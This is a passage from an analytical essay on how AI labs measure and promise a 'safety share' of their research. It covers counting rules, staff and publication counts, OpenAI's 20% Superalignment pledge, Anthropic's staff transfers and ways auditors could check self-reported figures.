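University rankings have a similar problem with papers written by several authors. Under "full counting", each author gets one credit. Under "fractional counting", the authors share one credit. Full counting is similar to the significant-objective rule because a small contributor gets as much credit as a large one, while fractional counting is a form of proportional allocation. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) points out that the two methods give the same result for a paper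 with only one author. The second lab's shares are equal for the same reason.

Gauffriau (2020), in *Validation of counting methods in bibliometrics*, notes that switching methods changes the order of universities in the Leiden Ranking, which lets users choose between the two. *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012* (2012) compared the methods using the share of each university's publications that are among the 10% most cited. The two results had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match, but some universities did much better under one method. Nearly all the universities that gained most from full counting were strong in medicine.

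A later analysis of 500 universities, *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015), found that fractional counting lowered this indicator by more than four percentage points at some universities. At others it made almost no difference or raised it slightly. We can't use these citation figures to estimate how large the differences between AI labs would be, but they show that a counting method can favor institutions that do a certain kind of work, even when it hardly changes the overall pattern. With only a few frontier labs to compare, a change in one lab's position would matter more than a high correlation across the group.

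Both rankings of the two invented labs may be right. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) says that full and fractional counting can be seen as measuring different concepts, with full counting measuring participation. The second lab does more work that is only for safety (150 units to 40), while the first lab does more safety work in total, if its percentages are right (178 units to 150). Most studies in the review that compare the two methods prefer fractional counting. That gives some support to proportional allocation, but anyone can divide a paper's credit equally among its listed authors, whereas an AI lab has to estimate its percentages.

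### Converting one figure into another

If two labs use different rules, a reader could try to convert one lab's figure to match the other's. This is possible for the coefficient figure. Let *P* be the primary-purpose share with ties counted as capability, and *S* the significant-objective share. The coefficient share is then:

*P* + 0.4 × (*S* − *P*)

For the example lab, this is 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 22%. The formula works for any lab, whatever the size of its projects.

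The proportional share depends on the percentages inside each project, so *P* and *S* can only put limits on it. If a project's main aim is whatever accounts for more than half of the work, then safety-first projects are between 50% and 100% safety, and the other projects in *S* are between 0% and 50%. If the remaining projects contain no safety work, the proportional share must be between:

*P* ÷ 2 and (*P* + *S*) ÷ 2

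For the example lab, the limits are 5% and 25%, which are too far apart to show whether it does more safety work than the second lab.

The limits are wider still when a lab publishes only one of the two figures. If Anthropic followed the primary-purpose rule for the 6% figure that Soni reports, its proportional share was at least 3%. Without a figure for *S*, the upper limit is 53%, which would require every other project to be half for safety. That is not a serious estimate, but the 6% figure alone doesn't rule it out.

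Suppose a competitor then reported 15% under the significant-objective rule. Its proportional share could be anywhere from almost zero to 15%, so readers could not tell which company did more safety research. It would help if Anthropic also reported how much of its research compute went to projects with an important safety aim. If that figure had been 20%, Anthropic's proportional share would have been between 3% and 13%.

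## What outsiders have found by counting staff and papers

Labs rarely publish figures that a reader could convert in this way, so outsiders have estimated safety effort from what they can see, mainly each lab's staff and publications. Every estimate depends on a counting rule, though the people who made the estimates did not describe their choices that way.

### A count of 373 safety staff

For a column in March 2026, the journalist Parmy Olson asked several labs for staff figures. They declined, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to investigate. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people it estimated the four employed. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) used these figures to argue that the companies' spending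 does not match what they say about safety.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It defined safety broadly. According to the full column, which Mint reprinted, the definition covered aligning AI with human values, keeping systems secure and preventing harm to users' mental health. Glass.ai also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary safety fellows, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, so they could be among the 373 but not the 11,000.

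Glass.ai looked for people who work on safety full time, which is close to applying the primary-purpose rule to people instead of projects. The wide definition covered more kinds of safety work but still excluded people who spend only part of their time on it, such as an engineer who works on refusals one day a week.

Olson acknowledges that the search probably missed relevant staff at every company. Someone listed only as a "research engineer" may work on safety full time, and some people have no public profile.

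OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none offered its own figure. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams. Google DeepMind said safety had always been a top priority and that an extensive team worked on it across the company. xAI did not reply.

Anthropic gave the most specific answer, which contained two objections. The first was that safety is part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", which is an argument for counting integrated work. The second was that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for Anthropic "materially understates the number of people whose day job is reducing risks" from advanced AI. Here Anthropic accepted counting people by their main job but disputed Glass.ai's count, a dispute it could have settled by giving its own count.

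The example lab shows how much the first objection could matter, because the same amount of safety work can produce very different staff counts. Suppose its 1,000 units are 1,000 people. If everyone specializes in either safety or capability, a perfect count by main job would give 178 safety staff, the same total as under proportional allocation. If everyone on a project divides their time the same way, the count would include only the 100 people in the last two projects, plus 100 ties in supervision methods, where people split their time evenly between safety and capability.

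The undercount in the second objection would have to be very large to change the overall picture. If Glass.ai found only half of the full-time safety staff, the true share would be 6.8%. For the true share to be 10%, Glass.ai would have to have missed about two out of three. The count is fairly good evidence that full-time safety staff are a small minority at these companies, as long as the estimate of total staff is roughly right. It is much weaker evidence about how much of the companies' research is for safety.

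### Share of staff and share of researchers

The 11,000 employees include people who sell products, run offices and negotiate contracts. If a third of all employees did research and all 373 safety staff were researchers, safety staff would make up about 10% of researchers. Both assumptions are illustrative, and the second is almost certainly wrong, because the definition of safety staff includes security and other work that may not be research.

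Job advertisements suggest that non-research work is a growing part of these companies. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined open positions in early March, the same month as Olson's column. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. These figures describe vacancies, not existing staff, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. But they suggest a problem with tracking safety staff as a share of the whole company. If the four companies hired another 1,000 salespeople and nobody else, the safety share would fall from 3.4% to 3.1% with no change in research.

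Comparisons between labs have a similar problem. Denain and Hutcheson note that Google's existing sales organization distributes DeepMind's Gemini models. DeepMind may therefore need fewer salespeople of its own than OpenAI or Anthropic, which would make the share of its staff working on safety look higher.

### Narrower staff counts

An earlier figure came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work, and that only about 16 remained after a series of departures. As an insider, he knew what his colleagues did, which Glass.ai had to infer from public profiles. But his definition was much narrower and presumably left out most work on security or users' mental health. A reader who compared his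 16 with a later count based on a wide definition could mistake the change of definition for rapid growth.

In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular grading of AI companies. It asked about teams focused primarily on technical safety research, including how many full-time-equivalent researchers and engineers they had. It told companies to count each person once, by primary team, which again applies the primary-purpose rule. It also asked them to distinguish immediate product safety, such as preference training and jailbreak prevention, from longer-term research.

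Good answers would have been more useful than the Glass.ai estimate because they would have counted only technical staff and used one definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported "10+" for a team that works on immediate product safety.

### Finke's count of posts and papers

Publications are easier to find than people because labs list them on their own websites. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publication index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while the DeepMind index begins in 2023. As mentioned earlier, a language model classified the publications by their titles.

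Rounding each title to yes or no resembles the primary-purpose rule, with a fairly demanding threshold. Finke had the model split each title's probability among safety, capability and other, so a title rated 45% safety, 30% capability and 25% other would not count as safety, even though safety was the most likely topic.

The percentages also mean something different from those in proportional allocation. A 60% probability means the model is moderately confident that the work is about safety, not that 60% of the work is for safety. A title may also reveal a paper's subject but not why the lab paid for it, so the model could classify the cost-cutting interpretability study described earlier as safety research.

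Finke estimated that Anthropic's safety share had clearly fallen over time, OpenAI's had risen, and DeepMind's had risen slightly from a base that included a lot of applied and experimental work. The ranking was uncertain because the three labs' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety-focused lab came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

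Finke also offered a less worrying explanation for Anthropic's decline: the lab may have kept doing the same share of safety research while its product teams, such as the one behind its programming tool Claude Code, began to publish more. The three collections are also hard to compare, because OpenAI seems to publish fewer, more important posts than Anthropic, and adding a paper to DeepMind's index is easier than getting a post onto a company's front page. Finke considered treating every item as equal the biggest fault of the analysis.

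### A missing blog and unpublished research

Readers soon noticed that Finke's program had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place the company publishes many of its safety posts. One reader used an AI model to compile a partial list of 15 missing items, including work on honesty tests and a joint evaluation exercise with OpenAI. Finke accepted the criticism and suggested that a second version include the missing items.

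Fifteen posts are a lot compared with the 86 in the sample. If half of the 86 were about safety, adding 15 more safety posts would raise the share from 50% to 57%. The omission could also create a false trend. Suppose a lab publishes ten safety posts and ten others every year, then starts putting half of its safety posts on a separate site. A program that searches only the main site would find that the safety share had fallen from 50% to 33%. This may explain part of Anthropic's apparent decline, but finding out how much would require adding the missing posts and repeating the analysis.

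A more fundamental objection was that labs keep most of their work on frontier language models secret, especially when it would help competitors improve their own models. They are more willing to publish safety research. Suppose a lab completes 100 research projects of equal size, 10 on safety and 90 on capability. It publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the capability projects. Safety then makes up 47% of its publications but 10% of its research.

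If the lab published 18 capability projects instead of nine, its published safety share would fall to 31%, even though its research hadn't changed. A falling share can therefore mean that a lab has become more open about its capability work, which is close to Finke's own explanation for Anthropic.

Finke replied that successful capability research would probably become public after a delay of about six months. This may be true of some ideas, particularly those that other researchers rediscover. But publications would give a fair picture of a lab's research only if nearly all of it eventually appeared and the delay was similar for safety and capability work.

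DeepMind publishes a great deal of scientific work that has little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers its published safety share. Leaving this work out would better show how much of DeepMind's frontier model research is for safety and make the comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic fairer, but it would not account for capability work that is kept secret.

### How earlier researchers chose safety papers

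An earlier study avoided some of these problems by not calculating a safety share. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wanted to find safety topics that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were neglecting, so that governments and charities could fund them. They looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on the company websites and on a server where researchers post papers before publication. On the server, they searched titles for safety terms and included only papers whose first author listed one of the three companies as an affiliation.

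They kept a paper if it was relevant to developing AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They judged this from the title and abstract, and read more of the paper if necessary. A paper could qualify even if it also made models more useful, so this step resembled the significant-objective rule. They then assigned each paper to the one category that fit best, out of 11 research categories, which was closer to the primary-purpose rule.

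Delaney and colleagues' final list had 80 papers. The largest group, with 31 papers, was about making better use of human feedback, including preference training and supervision of tasks that people find hard to check. Another 19 were about interpretability. So more than 60% of the papers came from areas where safety and capability often overlap. Delaney and colleagues wrote that no clear boundary separates the two kinds of research.

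A stricter rule that excluded papers on human feedback would have cut the list to 49, and excluding interpretability papers as well would have cut it to 30. This test is crude, because some papers in those two groups may do little to improve capabilities, and some of the remaining 30 may do more.

The search also missed papers. Delaney and colleagues published a corrected version after finding that a coding error had excluded some. A DeepMind researcher listed three interpretability papers that even the corrected search had missed, because their titles lacked the right keywords and the company's website did not link to them. Adding them would raise interpretability from 24% to about 27% of the list. The definition of a paper was also disputed. The study followed each company's labels, so it included a set of informal research updates that Anthropic called a paper, but not comparable posts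 by DeepMind's researchers.

### More safety papers but a smaller safety share

The Future of Life Institute published a newer list in July 2026. It extends a collection by Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a project that monitored AI companies, and covers work released up to 31 May 2026. The list includes research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale risks from misuse or from AI systems that don't act as intended. It excludes research focused on capability, papers on models that invent facts, and the documents companies publish to describe new models.

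| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| **Total** | **46** | **28** | **40** |

From 2024 to 2025, the number of safety publications nearly doubled at Anthropic and fell at the other two labs. Finke found the opposite trend at all three. Both results can be right, because the first is a count and Finke's is a share. If Anthropic's other publications grew faster than its safety publications, its safety share would fall even as it published more safety research. The difference may also come from the blog that Finke missed, or from different views of which topics count as safety.

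The number of papers can help show whether a lab is contributing more to public knowledge about safety, but not whether it is giving safety a larger part of its effort. A year with two or three major projects may produce fewer papers than a year with many small ones. Finke suggested weighting each publication by its number of authors or by some other estimate of effort. This would help account for differences in project size, but a long list of authors may include people who spent a week on the project and others who spent a year.

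### Safety work that produces no papers

Some safety work never leads to a publication. Rohin Shah, the head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that his team's main difficulty had shifted from finding good ideas to putting them into practice. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse. Over the previous year or two, the team had therefore needed more people who would get an obvious improvement into the product and fewer who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

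If Shah is right, DeepMind could put more effort into safety while publishing fewer safety papers. That could explain the drop from 13 papers in 2023 to nine in 2025, but so could a real cut in safety research, or the trouble getting permission to publish that DeepMind safety researchers described to Finke. Staff counts may also miss the implementation work, because a software engineer's public profile may not mention safety.

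Labs also have reasons to withhold finished safety research. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing a defense can help attackers defeat it, and that research that improves capabilities can help competitors. The second reason applies most to the dual-purpose projects that are already hardest to classify. They therefore also considered which kinds of safety research would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or improve its products, instead of assuming that a company did only what it published.

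For now, public posts and papers cannot measure a lab's total safety effort. They show that certain work happened and roughly what it was about, but the amount of unpublished work could be large and could change from year to year.

A lab could make its publication counts much more informative by disclosing what share of its completed safety projects it published, and the same for capability projects. If a lab published eight safety papers and nine capability papers, and disclosed rates of 80% and 10%, a reader could calculate that it had completed ten safety projects and 90 capability projects. The lab would also need to give a separate rate for dual-purpose projects or explain what rule it used to sort them.

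Projects differ in size, so an estimate of effort would also require the staff time and compute each one used, including for implementation work that produces no papers. The lab could report how many researchers and engineers work mainly on safety and how much time the others spend on it. With a few years of these records, researchers could test whether publication counts rise and fall with the amount of safety work. If they did, outsiders could use publication counts as an easy guide to the amount of safety work between the lab's own reports.

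## What a promised share commits a lab to

A promised safety share is ambiguous in the same ways as a reported one, and also because the lab's compute may grow several times over before the promise expires. To judge whether a lab kept its word, a reader needs to know which work counts, what total the percentage applies to, and over what period the lab will measure it. Few of the promises and proposals made so far specify all three.

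### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

OpenAI's promise includes a percentage, a research topic and an end date of July 2027. The percentage applies to the compute OpenAI had secured by the day of the announcement, so the promise would become easier to keep as the company bought more chips. But OpenAI did not state how much compute that was, or whether "secured" included chips it had ordered but not yet received.

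The yearly amount was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites a source who said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the compute coming in the last year.

The difference is large. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's total compute then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. The table shows how much compute each reading would give to safety.

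| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

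The last row goes beyond what OpenAI wrote, but it is probably what many people understood. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". Without the words "to date", a reader could easily include chips OpenAI had not yet bought. The total in the last row is 15 times the total in the second and third rows. Even under the first reading, safety's share of the company's compute would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

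OpenAI also left unclear which work counted. It called the new team its main bet but expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling up new methods for use in products. It said the team's work would be in addition to existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer. But members of its previous alignment team were joining the new one, and OpenAI did not say whether the 20% included the compute they already used.

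The team's main goal was to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. An AI system that can do alignment research could probably do other AI research too. OpenAI could count the compute used to train the automated researcher as safety under the primary-purpose rule, but not under the strict exclusion rule. If the training took a lot of compute, the choice of rule could determine whether OpenAI reached 20%.

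### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's compute came from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which was reviewed every quarter. Between reviews the team could ask for extra "flex" compute, but executives routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

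The anonymous sources disagreed about whether the shortage began before or after the boardroom crisis of November 2023, but they agreed on the main point. Leike also wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". This is good evidence that the team got far less compute than it had reason to expect.

This is weaker evidence that OpenAI had broken the literal terms of its pledge, because only ten months of the four years had passed. *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at 1–2% of compute. The figure is second-hand and comes without a total, but it would fit a reading of the pledge in which most of the compute arrives in the last year. Under that reading, a company could postpone delivery for three years, so the pledge would be little help to a team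 that needs chips this quarter.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research. OpenAI could still count that work toward the 20% of compute it had pledged, because the pledge was to a problem, not a particular team. But outsiders could no longer compare one team's budget with the 20%. If OpenAI moved the work into projects mainly for capability, it would count none of the work under the primary-purpose rule and each entire project under the significant-objective rule.

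OpenAI could have avoided most of these disputes with a more specific promise. For example, it could have said that in every quarter until July 2027, projects mainly about superintelligence alignment would get at least 20% as much compute as the whole company was using on 5 July 2023. It would also have had to disclose the 2023 amount, at least to an auditor.

### One third of research budgets

Other targets come from outside the labs. Gan notes that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argued in 2024 that at least one third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use.

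A budget normally covers one year, which helps to settle the period over which the share is measured. But it includes salaries as well as chips, so a lab could spend a third of its budget on safety without using a third of its compute. Suppose a lab spends 70% of its R&D budget on compute and 30% on staff. It could reach a third by giving safety two-thirds of the staff money and only 19% of the compute money.

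The example lab would already meet the target under the significant-objective rule, since it could report 40%, but it would miss the target under every other rule. It would need another 233 units of safety work under the primary-purpose rule with ties counted as capability, which is more than its current preference training. Under the strict exclusion rule it would need another 293 units, equal to almost half of its large-scale training. The same demand could therefore require no change or a drastic one, depending on the rule. The phrase "ethical use" makes the target even broader, because it could include work on fairness or privacy, which none of the lab's five projects covers.

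### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's proposal sets shares of compute instead of money. It would require a minimum share for serving customers and another for safety research that the lab does openly, which together limit capability research. For example, if the law required at least 50% of compute for customers and 20% for safety, no more than 30% could go to capability research. With only the safety minimum, a lab could take all of the extra safety compute from its customers without slowing its capability research.

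The requirement to publish also discourages mislabeling, because a lab that passed off valuable capability research as safety would have to share the results with its competitors. It would be less effective against padding, because a lab could meet a minimum compute share by running larger experiments than it needed and publishing the results, even if nobody learned much from them. Any promise about inputs has this weakness, whatever the counting rule.

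### Which total to use

Lawmakers who set a minimum, or a lab that makes a promise, would have to choose whether the share is of all compute or only of R&D compute. The choice affects what the lab can do to comply. A lab might use 50 units of compute for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. If it promises 10% of all compute to safety, it must double its safety research to 10 units.

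If the lab promises 10% of R&D compute, it needs only 5.5 units of safety research, because R&D uses 55. It could also keep the promise without adding any safety research, by moving 5 units from capability research to serving customers. R&D would then use 50 units, and the existing 5 units of safety research would be 10% of that. This may satisfy someone who wants slower capability research, but not someone who hoped for more safety research.

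If the total is instead all compute, safety's share would fall from 5% to 2.5% when the lab bought another 100 units of chips to serve more customers, even with no change in research. The lab could reasonably object to a promise that forced it to expand safety research whenever its chatbot became more popular.

A share of R&D compute is better for a claim about research priorities, while a share of all compute is better for showing what safety receives compared with the rest of the business. An absolute amount, like the one in OpenAI's pledge, helps a safety team plan but becomes less demanding as the lab grows. A lab could promise both a share of R&D compute and a minimum amount that does not fall if R&D shrinks.

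### OpenAI's compute moves in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI gave another 20% figure, unrelated to the pledge. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system added about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covered. OpenAI required monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. For Astra, its newest model, it extended the requirement to all tool use.

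The total here is the compute used by the work being monitored, not all of the company's compute. If that work used 300 of a lab's 1,000 units, monitoring would add 60 units, or 5.7% of the new total of 1,060. Monitoring is also an operating cost, not research, so OpenAI could not count it toward a promise about safety research.

Compute taken from a frontier model does not necessarily go to safety. That same month, on 7 August, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models started with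 almost three times as much compute as the Astra class, and that the total fell by about 2%.

A lab that promises to move a share of its compute should therefore state where the compute will go as well as where it will come from, and give the total used to calculate the share. Suppose the example lab's units now measure compute, and it promises to move "5–10% of compute" from training new models to safety work. That would be 30–60 units if the total is large-scale training, 50–100 if it is all R&D, and 100–200 if it also includes serving customers and R&D is half of the lab's compute. Under the primary-purpose rule, the lab's safety share could rise from 10% to between 13% and 30%.

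The share might not rise. If the lab gave the compute to its supervision methods, it would still report 10% if ties count as capability and 4% under the strict exclusion rule.

### Anthropic's staff transfers

A lab can also promise to assign people to safety work. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with the voluntary steps his company was taking toward them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from the teams that train and run models, and the second included senior technical leaders.

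Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the newsletter thezvi's commentary on its stock-market filing, so 100 people are just under 2% of its staff. They are a larger share of its technical staff. Adding them to the 119 full-time safety staff that Glass.ai found in March would be an increase of more than 80%, though Anthropic said that count was too low.

The length of the transfers matters just as much. Amodei tied the wider effort to a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A transfer of 100 people would contribute about 12 person-years of work if it lasted six weeks and 100 if it lasted a year.

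The transfers also cover more than safety research. Mathur reports that Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and was replacing outside software with its own. This could help stop criminals or foreign governments from stealing a model, but most of it is probably engineering, not research. The announcement is evidence of a real shift in effort, particularly because senior people moved, but we can't use it to calculate the share of research that goes to safety.

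Even without the extra staff, the delay could also raise safety's share of Anthropic's R&D compute for a while if chips meant for the postponed training run sit idle or are used to serve customers.

### Anthropic's stock-market filing

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its finances in detail, but Anthropic's draft stock-market filing did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, The Indian Express reported in September. In the draft, Anthropic did tell investors that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on safety investments were unclear.

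Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. A promise to spend 5% on safety would have meant about $630 million if it applied to all operating expenses, or about $370 million if it applied only to compute and infrastructure.

Multiplying either total by the 6% share that Anthropic reported for July 2026 does not give a reliable estimate of spending on safety research. That share was for one week and covered only R&D compute, while the $7.33 billion was for a whole year and included the cost of serving customers. If July's share had applied throughout 2025, safety research would have used less than $440 million of compute, because some of the chips served customers.

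In a 2026 filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. If no chips belong permanently to safety research, the lab can change the safety share quickly without buying or selling anything. An annual average could hide this. For example, a lab that gave safety 20% of its compute in the last quarter and nothing before that would report 5% for the year if its total compute stayed constant. Measuring the promised share every month or quarter would protect safety researchers better.

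### Whether customers or capability research should pay

If a lab increases safety's share of its compute, some other share has to fall. Gan compares taking the compute from customers with taking it from capability research. The model covers one lab during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts. In the reference case, which uses the shares given earlier (50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers), the period lasts 18 months.

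Gan assumes that extra compute speeds up capability research, but with diminishing returns. In the main scenario:

pace of progress = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here *K* is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. *F* is how capable the lab's models are, and φ(*F*) is how productive those models make research. By the end of the period, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as it did at the start.

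Suppose the lab doubles its safety share from 5% to 10%. If it takes the compute from capability research, capability research's share falls from 50% to 45%, and its pace at any given date and level of capability falls to √0.9, or about 95%, of what it was. Applying the formula to the whole period gives a delay of about 18 days. If the lab takes the compute from customers instead, capability research stays on schedule, but customers have 11% less compute for the whole 18 months.

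So a lab can keep a promise to raise its safety share without slowing down. Both options add the same amount of safety compute, but only one delays more capable models.

The delay both helps and hurts safety. In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk, and slower progress gives that knowledge more time to grow before each new level of capability. But some of the risk accumulates every month that an AI model is in use, and slower progress means more months at each level. The rest of the risk comes from the capability gains themselves and is the same whether they happen quickly or slowly.

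Gan judges the two options by how much risk each removes for a given loss of service to customers. The answer depends largely on what happens when capability research ends. If the lab can immediately use the freed chips for customers, their share jumps from 45% to 95%. Each month of delay then loses customers a lot of service, so less is lost by taking the safety compute from them during the takeoff period. If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, a delay loses them much less, and capability research should give up compute as well. In the baseline case, the threshold between these two results is a customer share of 63.5% after the period ends.

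Under the model's baseline assumptions, a lab should also concentrate the safety compute it takes from customers early in the period, because knowledge gained early reduces more of the remaining risk. By the same reasoning, a promise to provide most of the compute in the final year would be worth less than a promise to spread the same total evenly. This applies only roughly to OpenAI's pledge, because the model describes a later and much faster stage of AI development.

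In the main comparison, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Spending that compute early on safety reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These are modeled results, not measurements, and they depend on starting probabilities that Gan assumed. The model represents competition from other labs only as a deadline for each advance in capability.

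### Fixed shares and capability spillover

A regulator may have to set a safety share before anyone knows how well safety research works. To estimate the loss from this uncertainty, Gan compares each fixed share with the one the regulator would have chosen with full information, and looks for the share with the smallest worst-case loss. The loss is small unless safety work also advances capability.

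This gives limited support for making a fixed promise early. Gan chose both the regulator's share and the fully informed one from the same set of fixed shares. The result therefore shows that a regulator loses little by choosing a fixed share without full information, but not that a fixed share works as well as one the regulator can revise as evidence comes in.

The exception for spillover matters because much safety research is dual-purpose. If safety work speeds up capability research, a higher safety share also changes when new capabilities arrive and how much service customers lose, so a share that seemed manageable may turn out not to be. The finding is most reassuring for promises under the strict exclusion rule and least reassuring for those under the significant-objective rule. If the example lab promised to keep its 40% share under the significant-objective rule, 36 of the 40 percentage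 points would come from projects that also build capability.

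## How a self-reported figure could be checked

To check a safety share, an auditor has to confirm how much effort each project used and whether the lab classified it correctly. For compute, the amount is easier to confirm than the classification. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. An auditor could, for example, compare a lab's logs with its chip purchases and electricity bills. The lab still needs accounting rules, because ambiguity about what to include creates loopholes. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns of the same problem in laws that use compute thresholds.

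Checking the classification requires different evidence under each counting rule.

| Rule | What an auditor would need | What a second assessor could probably repeat | Where assessors would probably differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary purpose | Proposals, approval minutes, budget requests and a written tie-break | Sorting projects with one dominant aim | Near-ties, such as supervision methods |
| Significant objective | Stated aims and a written threshold for "significant" | Finding whether the documents state a safety aim | Whether the aim is important enough |
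| Proportional allocation | Time records, compute logs by task, or a written costing method | The arithmetic | Percentages for work that serves both aims at once |
| Strict exclusion | Tests of models with and without the method, and records of who later used it | Measured effects | Forecasts of future uses |

For the primary-purpose rule, the best documents are those that staff wrote before they knew the lab would publish a safety share. Interviews can fill some gaps. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. An auditor could use the same kinds of evidence to find out why executives approved a project.

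A threshold for "significant" has to be specific enough that two people would apply it the same way. "Safety is important to this project" is too vague. A much better threshold is "The team can name a change it made for safety, and that work took at least 10% of its staff time", though managers may then aim for 10%.

Under the strict exclusion rule, an auditor could search the lab's code for signs that product teams use a safety team's methods. Much of this evidence appears only after the lab has published its figure, so the auditor would have to recheck old projects as well as check new ones.

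### Measuring agreement between assessors

The simplest way to check a classification is to have a second person repeat it from the same records without seeing the first person's answers. The records have to be detailed. In the climate-aid studies, reviewers with only short descriptions seemed to find far more errors than those with detailed project information.

The percentage of projects on which two assessors agree can be misleading if most projects belong in one category. Suppose each assessor sorts 100 projects and puts 10 of them under safety. They agree on 90 projects, which sounds impressive, but two people sorting at random in those proportions would agree on about 82. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

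κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. Of the projects each assessor called safety, the other agreed on only five.

Kappa gives every project equal weight, whatever its size. If two assessors of the example lab disagree only about supervision methods (project C), they agree on four of the five projects and on 90% of the units, but one reports a safety share of 10% and the other 20%. An auditor should therefore publish both assessors' shares next to the kappa.

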